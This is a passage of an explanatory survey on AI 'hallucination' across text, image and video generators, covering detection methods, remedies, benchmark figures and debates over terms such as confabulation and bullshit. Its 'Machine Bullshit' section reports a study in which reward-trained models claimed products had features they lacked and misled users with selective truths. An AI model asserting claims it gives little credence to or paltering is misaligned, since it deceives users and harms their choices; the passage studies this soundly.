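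As evidence, the paper measured local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which similar internal states vary. In PixArt-Σ, a diffusion model for images, it was about 5.0 for coherent prompts and 12.5 for paradoxical ones. The paper reported that uncertain inputs had two to three times the dimensionality of ordinary ones in both types of model, but its figures for language models show a smaller difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value was 11.8 for factual questions, 15.1 for questions that led to hallucination and 18.1 for impossible questions, so impossible questions had about 1.5 times the dimensionality of factual ones. The three language models in the same comparison had ratios between 1.3 and 1.6.

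Even a matching ratio would have been weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since many different processes could make internal states more varied. Using paradoxical prompts, which are obviously difficult, was also a problem, because generators draw six-fingered hands in response to ordinary prompts. Ruscio and Thompson reported a causal test only for language models, not for PixArt-Σ. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two language models and used it to force a refusal whenever it detected an uncertain input, which raised refusals on such inputs from zero to nearly 100%.

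Diffusion language models are another difficulty for this account. They have to pick tokens, as autoregressive models do, so under this account they should produce fluent falsehoods. Guo and Tan found plenty of these, but also text that had collapsed into empty symbols.

The October 2026 version of the paper drops the general theory and covers only how language models select the first token of an answer. Its appendix lists serious errors in the version that Ruscio and Thompson had submitted for review. For instance, their code had applied a normalisation step twice to the network's final state. The top token they reconstructed from that state matched each model's real choice in only 16% to 88% of cases, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. The appendix doesn't mention PixArt-Σ or explain why they dropped the comparison with images. Ruscio and Thompson no longer make the claim about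 images, but the appendix doesn't show that the correction refuted it.

Generators of every type have trouble undoing an early mistake, a more modest similarity that appears in several studies of other questions. An autoregressive language model that has begun with "Polynomial" continues with a phrase that fits it. Guo and Tan found that the diffusion language models they tested can't revise a token once they have filled it in, even if later words make it implausible. The image model Infinity adds detail to a wrong layout, and the video model Wan 2.1 largely determines a moving object's path early in generation.

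The evidence for this varies in quality. Researchers intervened inside Wan 2.1, whereas Qiao and colleagues inspected Infinity's intermediate images, and Guo and Tan's explanation rests partly on reading faulty outputs. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) observes that many studies of autoregressive image generation encounter errors that spread from token to token but lack a unifying theory of how this happens. Such a theory also would not explain where the first error comes from. A language model, for example, can get a birth year wrong in a single token without any earlier error.

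## Testing whether detectors and remedies carry over

If one fault caused both the invented acronym and the six-fingered hand, a method that detects or prevents one should help with the other, perhaps after some adaptation. Researchers have developed most such methods for a single medium, so the evidence comes mainly from methods that look alike in different media, plus a few tried in several.

### Asking the same question twice

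Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on text. A model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. A model that has learned a birthday should give the same date both times, but one that is guessing probably won't.

The table shows the effect on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, are approximate.

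| Model | Wrong before | Wrong after | Wrong answers removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 68% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 68% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 33% | 92% |

The check removed fewer of Claude's errors, perhaps because Claude already abstained on a third of the questions and gave its remaining wrong answers more consistently.

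The probability that two answers differ has a simple formula:

Q = 1 − Σ p(y)²

Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the sum covers all possible answers. If the model guesses evenly among 365 dates, Q is 99.7%, so the check almost always catches the guess. If the model gives a popular misconception 95% of the time, Q is at most about 10%, so the check usually misses the error.

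*UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) combines an estimate of Q with a measure of how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. It predicted errors better than existing methods on questions about images, audio and video. The answers were text, so this mostly shows that the medium of the input matters little. Lau, Dao and colleagues also report good results for generated images and audio, where they compared uncertainty with a quality score because there was no single right output. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats consistently. *Uncertainty-o* (2025) describes a related check that makes small changes to the text, images, audio, video or 3D point clouds in a prompt and measures how much the answers change.

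### Watching a picture settle

Two runs of an image generator are supposed to produce different pictures, so a difference between them is not a sign of error. Aithal and colleagues instead look for instability within one run. At every denoising step, the network's output implies an estimate of the finished picture, and they measure how much this estimate varies:

Hal(x) = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) · Σ (x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − m)²

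In this formula, x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the estimate at step i, m is the average of the estimates, and the sum runs over the steps from T₁ to T₂. If a model is generating a single number and its last four estimates are 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01, the estimates have settled near 1. If they are 1.3, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.7, the variance is 500 times as large, and the result will probably fall in the gap between 1 and 2.

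For single numbers, a cut-off on this variance removed 95% of the failures and kept 98% of the good samples. For points in a plane, it removed 96% and kept 95%, and for the pictures of shapes both figures were 95%. It worked less well on hands, removing 80% of the malformed ones and keeping 81% of the good ones. The results for hands come from only 128 manually labelled pictures, 40 of them malformed. Filtering would leave 79 pictures, about 8 of them malformed, so the malformed share would fall from nearly a third to a tenth.

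The best steps to measure also depend on the data. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 or 20 steps for numbers and points. Pictures of shapes settled much earlier, so for those they used steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000. Someone applying the method to a new generator would need labelled examples to choose the steps and the cut-off.

### Whether both methods measure uncertainty

Detectors carry over in a loose sense, since each looks for signs that the model has not settled on one output. But the uncertainty is about different things. When a model is denoising a number that sits at 1.5, and both 1 and 2 would be good results, only a value in between is wrong, so the model can avoid the error by picking either one. A model that is guessing a birthday will almost certainly be wrong even if it settles on one date.

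*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) separates uncertainty caused by a vague prompt, which many different clips could satisfy, from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge. Two different clips of "a train" may reflect only the first kind, so a consistency check for images or video has to distinguish them. This problem is largely absent when a question has one right answer.

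Diffusion language models offer a partial test because they make factual errors but generate text by denoising. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, measured the entropy of each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words:

H = −Σ π(v) · log π(v)

Here π(v) is the probability of word v at that position. The tokens the model was filling in at that moment were the most informative, while those it had already filled in provided little information. Entropy was similar for true and false answers early in denoising, but the gap widened sharply near the end. This held for two models, LLaDA and Dream, on two sets of questions.

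Late uncertainty can therefore reveal factual fabrications as well as numbers that fall between clusters, though the signal isn't quite the same. Weng and colleagues measure how widely the model spreads its probability at one moment, while Aithal and colleagues measure how much one estimate moves over time. Entropy also helps to detect errors in autoregressive models, which have no denoising steps. Detectors that follow changes over time are closer to trajectory variance. *DynHD* (2026) trains one on how uncertainty rises and falls during denoising, because the shape of the curve varies considerably between questions, and *DeMTS* (2026) treats the same kind of record as a set of time series. A direct test would be to apply a detector trained on one of these records to pictures of hands.

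Both approaches would probably miss the second track at Glenfinnan. Viaducts with two tracks are common, so the image could settle on two tracks early, and a second run might well produce them again. In this respect, the error is more like a popular misconception than a sixth finger.

Detection for video is less developed. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes uncertainty methods for image and video generators as largely unexplored and notes that the method of Mei and colleagues gives only one confidence value for a whole task. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents a video model that also predicts its confidence in each small patch of each frame. According to the survey, such methods guarantee reliable confidence only for material like the training data, but the 2025 paper reports that its model could detect unfamiliar situations in tests with robots.

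### Scoring that makes abstention worthwhile

Because accuracy scores reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, which state in the question how much a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns zero, a model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is positive only when p exceeds the threshold

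t = L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A test can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version.

They added such rubrics to the SimpleQA questions for the same four models, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 5 to 18 points per hundred questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But at the two higher penalties, the models did not abstain enough to keep their scores above zero.

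The experiment mainly tested whether the scoring would encourage developers to adopt the two-answer check. Ordinary accuracy scoring would not, since the check lowered Gemini's score from 71% to 61% and lowered the other three models' scores too. With the rubric stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, but at a penalty of zero the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They did not train a model on these rubrics, so the experiment shows that the incentive changes but not how much training on them would reduce fabrication.

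An image generator can't answer "I don't know", but the software around it can discard an unstable picture and start again from new noise. This resembles abstention, and a developer could set a stricter cut-off for trajectory variance where mistakes are more serious. Trajectory variance is not a probability, so the developer would first have to measure how often pictures with a given variance are malformed.

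Resampling, or generating again when a detector rejects an output, works when the model usually gets something right and the detector can recognise its mistakes. It can therefore help with malformed hands but not with facts the model never learned. At the rates measured on hands, a generator would need about 1.6 attempts for each picture that passed the filter, and nine in ten of those pictures would be good. If a chatbot kept guessing a birthday it had never learned until two answers matched, the matching date would be right about once in 365 times.

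The same limit applies to retraining a model on its own filtered output. Bhosale and colleagues repeatedly generated pictures of playing cards, used a rule-checking program to remove the invalid ones, and trained a new model on the original data plus the valid pictures. Over six rounds, the share of invalid cards fell from 8.0% to 1.1%. The valid cards gave the model more examples of the pattern it had to learn, but a language model's own birthday guesses would give it no new information about birthdays.

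The closest video counterpart to open-rubric scoring is the patch-by-patch confidence model. Its developers trained it with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence. A robot can use the confidence map to avoid relying on low-confidence parts of a predicted clip, although the model still generates those parts.

### Sharpening the score

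Bhosale and colleagues tried to prevent malformed images by correcting the overly smooth score, which lets a diffusion model produce blends of realistic pictures. Their method, Variance-Guided Score Modulation (VSM), adds a penalty to training:

penalty = average of 1 / (‖J‖² + η)

J describes how quickly the score changes as the picture changes, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when J is small, so training pushes the score to change more sharply. The penalty matters most at low noise, near the end of generation. Calculating J in full is impractical because a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, which would give J about 2.4 billion entries. The method instead uses an approximation with one entry per value, based on the network's estimate of its variance.

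The table shows the share of failures without and with VSM.

| Images | Pixel model | Compressed-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23% → 5% | 20% → 17% |
| Playing cards | 22% → 2% | 18% → 8% |
| Shapes | 30% → 3% | 7% → 5% |
| Chessboards | 71% → 56% | 12% → 9% |

Bhosale and colleagues say VSM reduces failures by up to about 25%, which appears to mean percentage points. In relative terms, VSM removed nine tenths of the pixel model's failures on shapes but only a fifth on chessboards. The smaller reduction on chessboards fits the earlier doubts about whether smoothing explains most invalid boards.

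Too strong a penalty makes failures more common again, because it outweighs the basic task of removing noise. On chessboards, the sharper score did not push the model towards copying its training images, as it might have done. The number of valid boards that were not in the training set rose from about 61,000 to 77,000 out of 190,000. More than half of that increase came from having the network estimate its variance, even without the penalty.

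Chandran.C and colleagues sharpen the score during generation instead, which requires no retraining. They subtract a multiple of the score's Laplacian, a measure of how abruptly its slope changes:

new score = score − α · Laplacian

In their experiment with single numbers, this reduced the stray results from 250 to 28 per 100,000. On shapes, the share of pictures with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the share of good pictures stayed at about 92%. The correction mostly replaced impossible pictures with empty ones. For some purposes that is an improvement, since a blank picture, rather like "I don't know", is easier to notice and reject. Chandran.C and colleagues call the method destructive and acknowledge that it is sensitive to its settings. On images, each step that uses the method also takes seven network evaluations instead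 of one.

Score sharpening could in principle extend to video diffusion models, but both groups tested it only on numbers, points and still images. An autoregressive language model has no such score to sharpen. The nearest equivalent is to pick tokens less randomly, which favours those that are already more probable. Either method helps only when the model already has some basis for separating good outputs from bad ones. If a language model assigns 365 dates equal probability, reducing the randomness leaves them equal, and the model still has to guess.

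### Supplying facts and describing impossible events

Retrieval addresses missing knowledge by searching a collection of documents or the web and giving the model relevant passages along with the question. Kalai and colleagues list it among the effective remedies for text, but note that some questions will stay unanswerable, such as a person's birthday when nobody has published it. Retrieval also fits the results of Kim and colleagues, in which outside information corrected about a fifth of the errors that no rewording could fix.

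An image or video generator could use a photograph of the Glenfinnan Viaduct in the same way, and the photograph would supply the missing fact that the line has one track. Retrieval could therefore also help with errors about particular things in images and video. It should help less with a six-fingered hand, because the model has already trained on thousands of pictures of five-fingered hands.

For physical violations, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, use a language model to describe what should not happen. Given a prompt about water vapour touching cool glass, the language model works out that droplets should form gradually. It then writes a second prompt in which droplets cover the glass from the start. The video model denoises two clips in parallel, one for each prompt, and pushes the first away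 from the second:

ε̂ = ε₊ + λ · (ε₊ − ε₋) / ‖ε₊ − ε₋‖

Here ε₊ and ε₋ are the noise estimates for the wanted and unwanted clips, and λ sets the strength of the push. Dividing by the size of the difference keeps the push equally strong from the first step on. In ordinary negative prompting, where the user lists things to avoid, the difference is small at first and grows only after the model has fixed the layout. Li and colleagues found that a moving object's path settles early in the generation process in a smaller version of the same model, Wan 2.1. If the same is true of the larger model, early correction matters.

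On PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws, the method raised the larger Wan 2.1's score from 0.40 to 0.50. Another generator, CogVideoX-5B, improved only from 0.47 to 0.49. Physics scores hardly changed on a second benchmark, VideoPhy, which Hao and colleagues attribute partly to an automatic judge that isn't given the prompt. Chemical reactions still often looked wrong. Wan still scored 0.47 with a less specific negative prompt, so most of the gain came from how the method steers the clip, and a smaller part from reasoning about physics.

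Image generators accept negative prompts too, so the method could be adapted to hands. A simpler experiment by Bhosale and colleagues suggests describing the rule has a limited effect. They replaced a general prompt for a picture of a hand with 20 prompts that described five fingers, mostly in order from thumb to little finger, and picked one at random when generating. The share of malformed hands fell from 29.5% to 24.8%.

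The approach doesn't transfer to missing facts in text. A language model can describe droplets that appear too early because it has learned how condensation works. To describe a wrong meaning of PGGB and steer away from it, the model would have to identify which meanings are wrong, and a model that could do that would have little need for the remedy.

### One detection system across media

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a single procedure for detecting errors in six tasks. Three involve describing images, videos or sounds, and the other three involve generating them from a prompt. A language model splits the description or the prompt into separate claims. Other models check each claim against the image, video or sound, and a final model weighs their results.

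The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. An F1 score combines the share of flagged claims that are errors with the share of errors that the detector flags. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for correct claims.

| Task | OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 | OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 83.0 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Text to image | 81.8 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
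| Video to text | 77.1 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Text to video | 75.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Audio to text | 74.1 | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| Text to audio | 73.4 | 67.2 | 65.3 |

OmniHallu can use either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4.1 as its final model. With GPT-4.1, it did slightly worse on both image tasks than the best earlier method, which used the same model. Its advantage on images therefore seems to come from the stronger model, GPT-5.2.

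The procedure is the same for images, video and audio, but each medium has its own set of checking models, and these sets differ in quality. When Yang and colleagues replaced the large video checkers with small ones, scores on the two video tasks fell by 14 and 16 points, more than the gap between images and audio. The ranking of the media may therefore mostly reflect the quality of the available checkers.

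Across media, invented objects were the easiest errors to detect, followed by wrong attributes, events and relations between things. This suggests that the kind of claim affects detection at least as much as the medium does. But detectors missed errors for different reasons in each medium: small or hidden objects in images, the order of events in videos, and overlapping sounds in audio.

All six tasks test whether an output agrees with its input, so OmniHallu covers prompt mismatch and descriptions that don't match what they describe. It has no task in which a model answers a factual question from memory, as with PGGB. For generated images, it checks only the claims in the prompt, so a six-fingered hand would pass unless the prompt mentioned fingers. Good results on all six tasks would show that one type of error can be detected in several media, but not whether the same detector works for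 other types.

Yang and colleagues also trained a single small model to judge claims from all the media, and it scored 78.9 without help from the specialised checkers. That figure pools the six tasks, and they did not train the model on one medium and test it on another, so it is unknown whether learning to spot errors in images helps a detector spot them in audio. They could find out by training one model on all the media except audio and another on all except audio and images, then comparing the two models' scores on audio.

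## Choosing the word and deciding whether one word should cover all three

OmniHallu calls the errors in all six of its tasks "hallucinations", although none of those tasks would reveal a false birthday, or a sixth finger when the prompt doesn't mention fingers. Someone who knew only the system's name might expect it to catch both. Most critics of the word "hallucination" object instead that it gives people a wrong idea of what a language model does. They have proposed several replacements, nearly always with chatbots in mind, so these may not suit pictures and videos.

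### Objections to "hallucination"

In psychology, a hallucination is a perceptual experience with no outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in a silent room. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that this is a poor comparison for a chatbot's errors. There is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Even if they did, hallucination is a failure of perception, whereas a chatbot asked about PGGB, for example, is producing an answer and has nothing to misperceive.

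The comparison is less strained for some systems that handle images. In the bench example, the captioning model was given a photograph and generated a caption that included an object not in it, which at least roughly resembles seeing things. A diffusion model starts from noise and repeatedly estimates what picture lies behind it, much as a person might see a face in television static. But it makes every picture this way, so the comparison applies to a correct hand with five fingers as much as to a mistaken one with six. Mjolsness used "hallucination" in this sense in 1986, to describe what the network was supposed to do.

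The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raise a related objection about text. Someone who sees a dagger that isn't there usually has reliable eyesight, so the hallucination is an exception. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that a chatbot's falsehoods are not exceptions, because the program is designed only to produce humanlike text, not to represent the world.

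They are right that a language model picks tokens by the same procedure whether the result is true or false, but the processing inside the network can differ. In the model that Anthropic studied, a familiar name could suppress the circuit for declining to answer even when the model lacked the information to answer. Whether true and false answers come from one process therefore depends on how detailed the description of the process is, which is the difficulty Craver raised about counting mechanisms.

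"Hallucination" is also a medical term. People without any illness can hallucinate, for example after a bereavement, but hallucinations can also be a symptom of schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, and Østergaard and Nielbo, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, call the AI usage "highly stigmatizing". This objection doesn't depend on how generators work, so it applies equally to text, images and video, and technical arguments for the word don't address it.

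Another complaint is that the word makes software sound human. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its technical report on GPT-4, but kept using the term. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" may sound better to customers than "mistake", though they have no direct evidence. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the usage "appalling" because it makes plain errors look like quirks.

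The metaphor may be harmless, since people use technical terms such as computer "mouse" without taking them literally, and the Cambridge Dictionary already lists the AI sense of "hallucination" separately. Pantsar and Fabry answer that people know a thermostat has no desires but may be less sure about a chatbot, especially one that apologises for its errors. This is plausible, but they don't measure the risk. Researchers could give two groups the same account of a chatbot's errors, with "hallucinated" in one version and "was wrong" in the other, and then ask how far each group would trust the chatbot and whom it would blame.

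### Confabulation

In psychiatry, a patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory with an invented account, without intending to deceive anyone. In a 2023 article for the technology site Ars Technica, Edwards proposed "confabulation" for chatbots because they also fill gaps with plausible material. The word suits an invented birthday well, because the training text lacked the date or mentioned it too rarely, and the model produced one anyway.

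*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons why people have come to prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". First, "confabulation" does not imply that a model perceives anything. Second, it is more considerate towards people with mental illness and does not suggest malice. Third, healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct everyday memories or tell stories, so the word need not imply a disorder.

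The second reason is weaker than it looks, because confabulation is also a symptom of dementia and brain damage. Fewer people know the term, so using it instead of "hallucination" may reduce the stigma, but the criticism of borrowing from psychiatry still applies.

Pantsar and Fabry also doubt the comparison with memory. People who confabulate about their past seem to remember events that never happened to them, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also often confabulate to make sense of their own lives, and there is no evidence that chatbots do this. These differences are real, but Edwards had acknowledged that ChatGPT does not work like a human brain. The comparison requires only a gap and something plausible to fill it, and researchers have good evidence of both for many factual errors.

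Smith and colleagues' 2023 definition, which Sui and colleagues quote, is stricter. It describes confabulation as generating incorrect narrative details that "are not recognized as such", so an evaluator would have to decide whether a model recognises its own error. If a network has a signal that a name is unfamiliar but invents a biography anyway, it is unclear whether the signal counts as recognition.

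Sui and colleagues also argue that confabulation has some value, because the tendency to confabulate may be connected to the ability to tell a coherent story. They trained a classifier to score how much a text reads like a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue. In all three, replies labelled as hallucinated had a higher average score than accurate ones. In one collection, hallucinated replies averaged 0.620 and accurate ones 0.518, but people had written the original replies. The most relevant collection for language models is the one where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies. There, hallucinated replies averaged 0.655 and accurate ones 0.638, a difference too small to tell us much about why language models make things up.

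"Confabulation" is more useful for comparing media than this debate about chatbots suggests. Grok filled a gap when it invented the masked agent's mouth and chin, and so does a scanner's software when it adds false structure to an image. If Sora had rarely or never seen the Glenfinnan Viaduct in training, the second track would be a similar case. These cases are more like the invented birthday than like a sixth finger, which appears even though the training photographs clearly show how many fingers a hand has.

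But "confabulation" now has competing technical meanings. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly than Edwards does and would exclude a wrong date if the chatbot gives the right one when someone rephrases the question. Anyone who reports a confabulation rate has to say which meaning they intend.

### Bullshit, soft and hard

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. An estate agent who tells every buyer that the street is quiet, without ever having checked, is bullshitting even if the street is quiet.

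Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. They distinguish two kinds. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound as if they had. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, without that intention.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have are to produce convincing text, as its designers built it to do. The paper adds, more tentatively, that the output may be hard bullshit, since the program's function is to seem like a person with beliefs.

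Pantsar and Fabry reject both versions. They argue that even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda, which ChatGPT lacks. Against the hard version, they argue that describing a program as if it had intentions does not give it any, and that if the intentions belong to the developers, the discussion is no longer about ChatGPT. They also see no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive users about what the program is.

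The objection to hard bullshit is persuasive, but the one to soft bullshit is less so. Soft bullshit requires only that an intention be absent, which makes the definition too easy to satisfy. A talking clock has no intention to tell the truth, and its announcements sound like statements of fact, so by the first half of the argument it would be a soft bullshitter even when it gave the right time. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish ChatGPT from rocks and books because it produces its own text and seems to perform speech acts, but that doesn't clearly exclude the clock.

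In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) raises two objections to the claim that language models are indifferent to truth. First, Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and if the concept didn't require one, it would also cover an actor rehearsing a script. Second, language models can track the truth indirectly, much as a compass helps people find north though it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence.

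Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipated something like the second point. They accept that a model can be right more often than chance, but reply that good bullshit often contains some truth because that makes it convincing. Both sides agree that ChatGPT's output is often true, and disagree about whether it matters why. Their disagreement is easier to settle if "indifferent to truth" means something researchers can test.

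If the claim means that a model has no information about whether it can answer correctly, or that such information never affects the answer, the evidence contradicts it. For example, altering a model's features for familiar names changes how often it declines to answer. If the claim means that the model does not care about the truth, it is probably correct, but it applies equally to the compass.

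These signals don't show that a model is committed to the truth, either. The evidence suggests that a model's answers can depend on such information to varying degrees, and that training may change how much they do.

### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a way to measure this dependence. They treat a model's "belief" in a statement as the probability it gives to the statement when they present it as a multiple-choice question. They then compare its beliefs with what it claims to users:

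BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

BI is the Bullshit Index and r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model calls half of the statements true and σ is 0.3. If its average belief is 0.8 for statements it asserts and 0.3 for those it denies, r is 0.83 and the index is 0.17. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, its claims hardly depend on its beliefs, and the index rises to 0.83. A model that consistently claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an index near zero, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Its r would be negative, so the sign of r distinguishes lying from sincerity.

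Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people rate highly, and in this case for immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, a user wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest option. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

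| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29 on its 0-to-1 scale. According to Liang and colleagues, the model had become less committed to reporting the truth without becoming much more confused about it.

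If training can change the index this much, indifference is not a fixed property of all language models, contrary to what the argument from ChatGPT's design suggests. The index also separates errors that people often group together. A model that has learned the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and repeats it, is asserting something to which it gives a high probability. Liang and colleagues would call this an honest mistake. "Bullshit" fits better when a model gives a statement little probability and asserts it anyway.

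"Bullshit" also covers some true statements. Liang and colleagues studied one such type, paltering, which means misleading people with literal truths, as when an assistant mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. After the training, paltering became more common and harmed users' choices more than any other type they measured. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch it. "Bullshit" is a poor synonym for "hallucination" because it leaves out some false statements and includes some true ones.

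The measurement is limited because a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is another output, which may not reveal everything the network has stored. The index is also undefined when a model's beliefs don't vary (σ = 0). This happens when the model gives every possible birthday the same tiny probability, which is the kind of guessing that critics have in mind. And people found it hard to agree on the types of bullshit, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

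Liang and colleagues tested only text. For video, researchers could use the generator's internal states, which Esmati and colleagues learned to decode, to estimate how plausible a clip is, and then compare that estimate with the plausibility of the finished clip. A weak correlation would suggest that the generator had information about physics and didn't use it. But "bullshit" would still be the wrong word for a clip that nobody presents as a record of anything, because there would be no statement whose truth anyone could be indifferent to.

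Some of the dispute is about the effects of the word "bullshit". Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when calling "bullshit" on an AI program is a good idea and when it might not be. Hicks, Humphries and Slater hope that the word will make people warier. Routledge, in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), argues that the word is counterproductive in education because it condemns the tools as a whole, when students need to learn how to question particular outputs.

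Hicks, Humphries and Slater also argued that "hallucination" misleads engineers because it suggests fixing the problem by giving the model better inputs, which in their view had worked poorly. That argument is weaker now, because retrieval, which gives the model better inputs, is among the more effective remedies when a model lacks a fact, though it does not prevent every false statement.

### Fabrication, mirage and undesirable output

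Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". The word describes what the model produced rather than a mental state, so it avoids implying perception and carries less of the stigma. But it can suggest intent, as it does in "fabricated evidence". It is also nearly useless for pictures, because an image generator makes up every picture, good or bad. "Factual fabrication" is clearer because it limits the word to statements of fact.

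Others have proposed "mirage" because they want to present false outputs as predictable results of the training data and the system's rules. On a hot day, light bends near the surface of a road and makes it look wet. A camera records the same effect, so the viewer's mind isn't the cause. But a mirage looks convincing, and some generation errors, such as a hand with eight fingers, don't.

Emily M. Bender and Nanna Inie criticised humanising language about AI in January 2026 and later proposed the term "undesirable output". The term works in any medium and doesn't imply that a model has a mind, but it also covers rude replies and pictures that infringe copyright. It also leaves open who finds the output undesirable. For example, a person floating upwards from a cliff in a video could be a fault or what the user asked for.

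Pantsar and Fabry doubt that people need a metaphor at all and suggest plain descriptions such as "factually incorrect" or "wrong". These are hard to improve on for false statements, but "factually incorrect" is less helpful for a picture, because an evaluator first has to establish whether anyone is making a claim.

### The terms applied to three failures

The table applies each term to a birthday that a chatbot invents, a six-fingered hand on a greeting card, and the bending carriage in one of OpenAI's sample Sora clips.

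| Term | False birthday | Six-fingered hand | Bending carriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Poor fit: the model had nothing to perceive | Fits the process loosely, but fits good hands equally well | Same problem as with the hand |
| Confabulation | Good fit if the model lacked the date | Poor fit: the training photographs show the right number of fingers | Poor fit: no particular fact is missing |
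| Bullshit | Fits if the model asserts a date to which it gives little probability | Does not fit: nobody has made a claim about hands | Does not fit, unless someone passes the clip off as real footage without checking |
| Fabrication | Good fit, but may suggest intent | Too broad: the whole picture is made up | Too broad, for the same reason |
| Mirage | Fits, because the date looks like a real answer | Fails once the viewer counts the fingers | Fits only viewers who miss the bend |
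| Undesirable output | Fits, but would also fit a rude reply | Fits, unless the user wanted six fingers | Fits, unless the user wanted a flexible train |
| Factually incorrect | Good fit | Fits only if someone presents the hand as normal | Fits only if someone presents the clip as a record |

"Undesirable output" is the only term that fits all three, but it is the least informative for an engineer. Supporters of the more informative terms developed them for chatbots, so those terms fit the birthday example best. None of them explains a sixth finger or a bending carriage. For these, a description of the visible fault, such as "malformed output" or "physical violation", is more useful than a word for a state of mind.

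If no single term describes all three failures well, the only remaining reason to share one would be convenience. People often use one word for a mixed group without trouble. Jewellers, for example, use "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

### Reasons to keep a shared word

The word "hallucination" is already established. Kim and colleagues found 91 papers on text with the word in their titles at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and researchers who work on images and video use it too. Abandoning it would make earlier work harder to find and new work harder to explain to the public. Kim and colleagues keep it as a general heading, with narrower terms underneath.

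A shared word can also prompt useful comparisons. Ho and colleagues worry that without a coherent understanding of hallucinations, developers will treat symptoms instead of causes, which is partly why they offer a single framework for text and images. Liu and colleagues also want a common language for comparing tests and discussing remedies. A researcher who knows that instability reveals stray numbers in a diffusion model might think to look for it in a diffusion language model, where a related signal helps.

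But researchers can compare failures without giving them the same name. Doctors compare viral and bacterial infections, and the comparison is useful partly because the separate names help them remember that antibiotics work only on bacterial ones. A shared name may encourage people to compare failures, but they still have to establish what the failures have in common.

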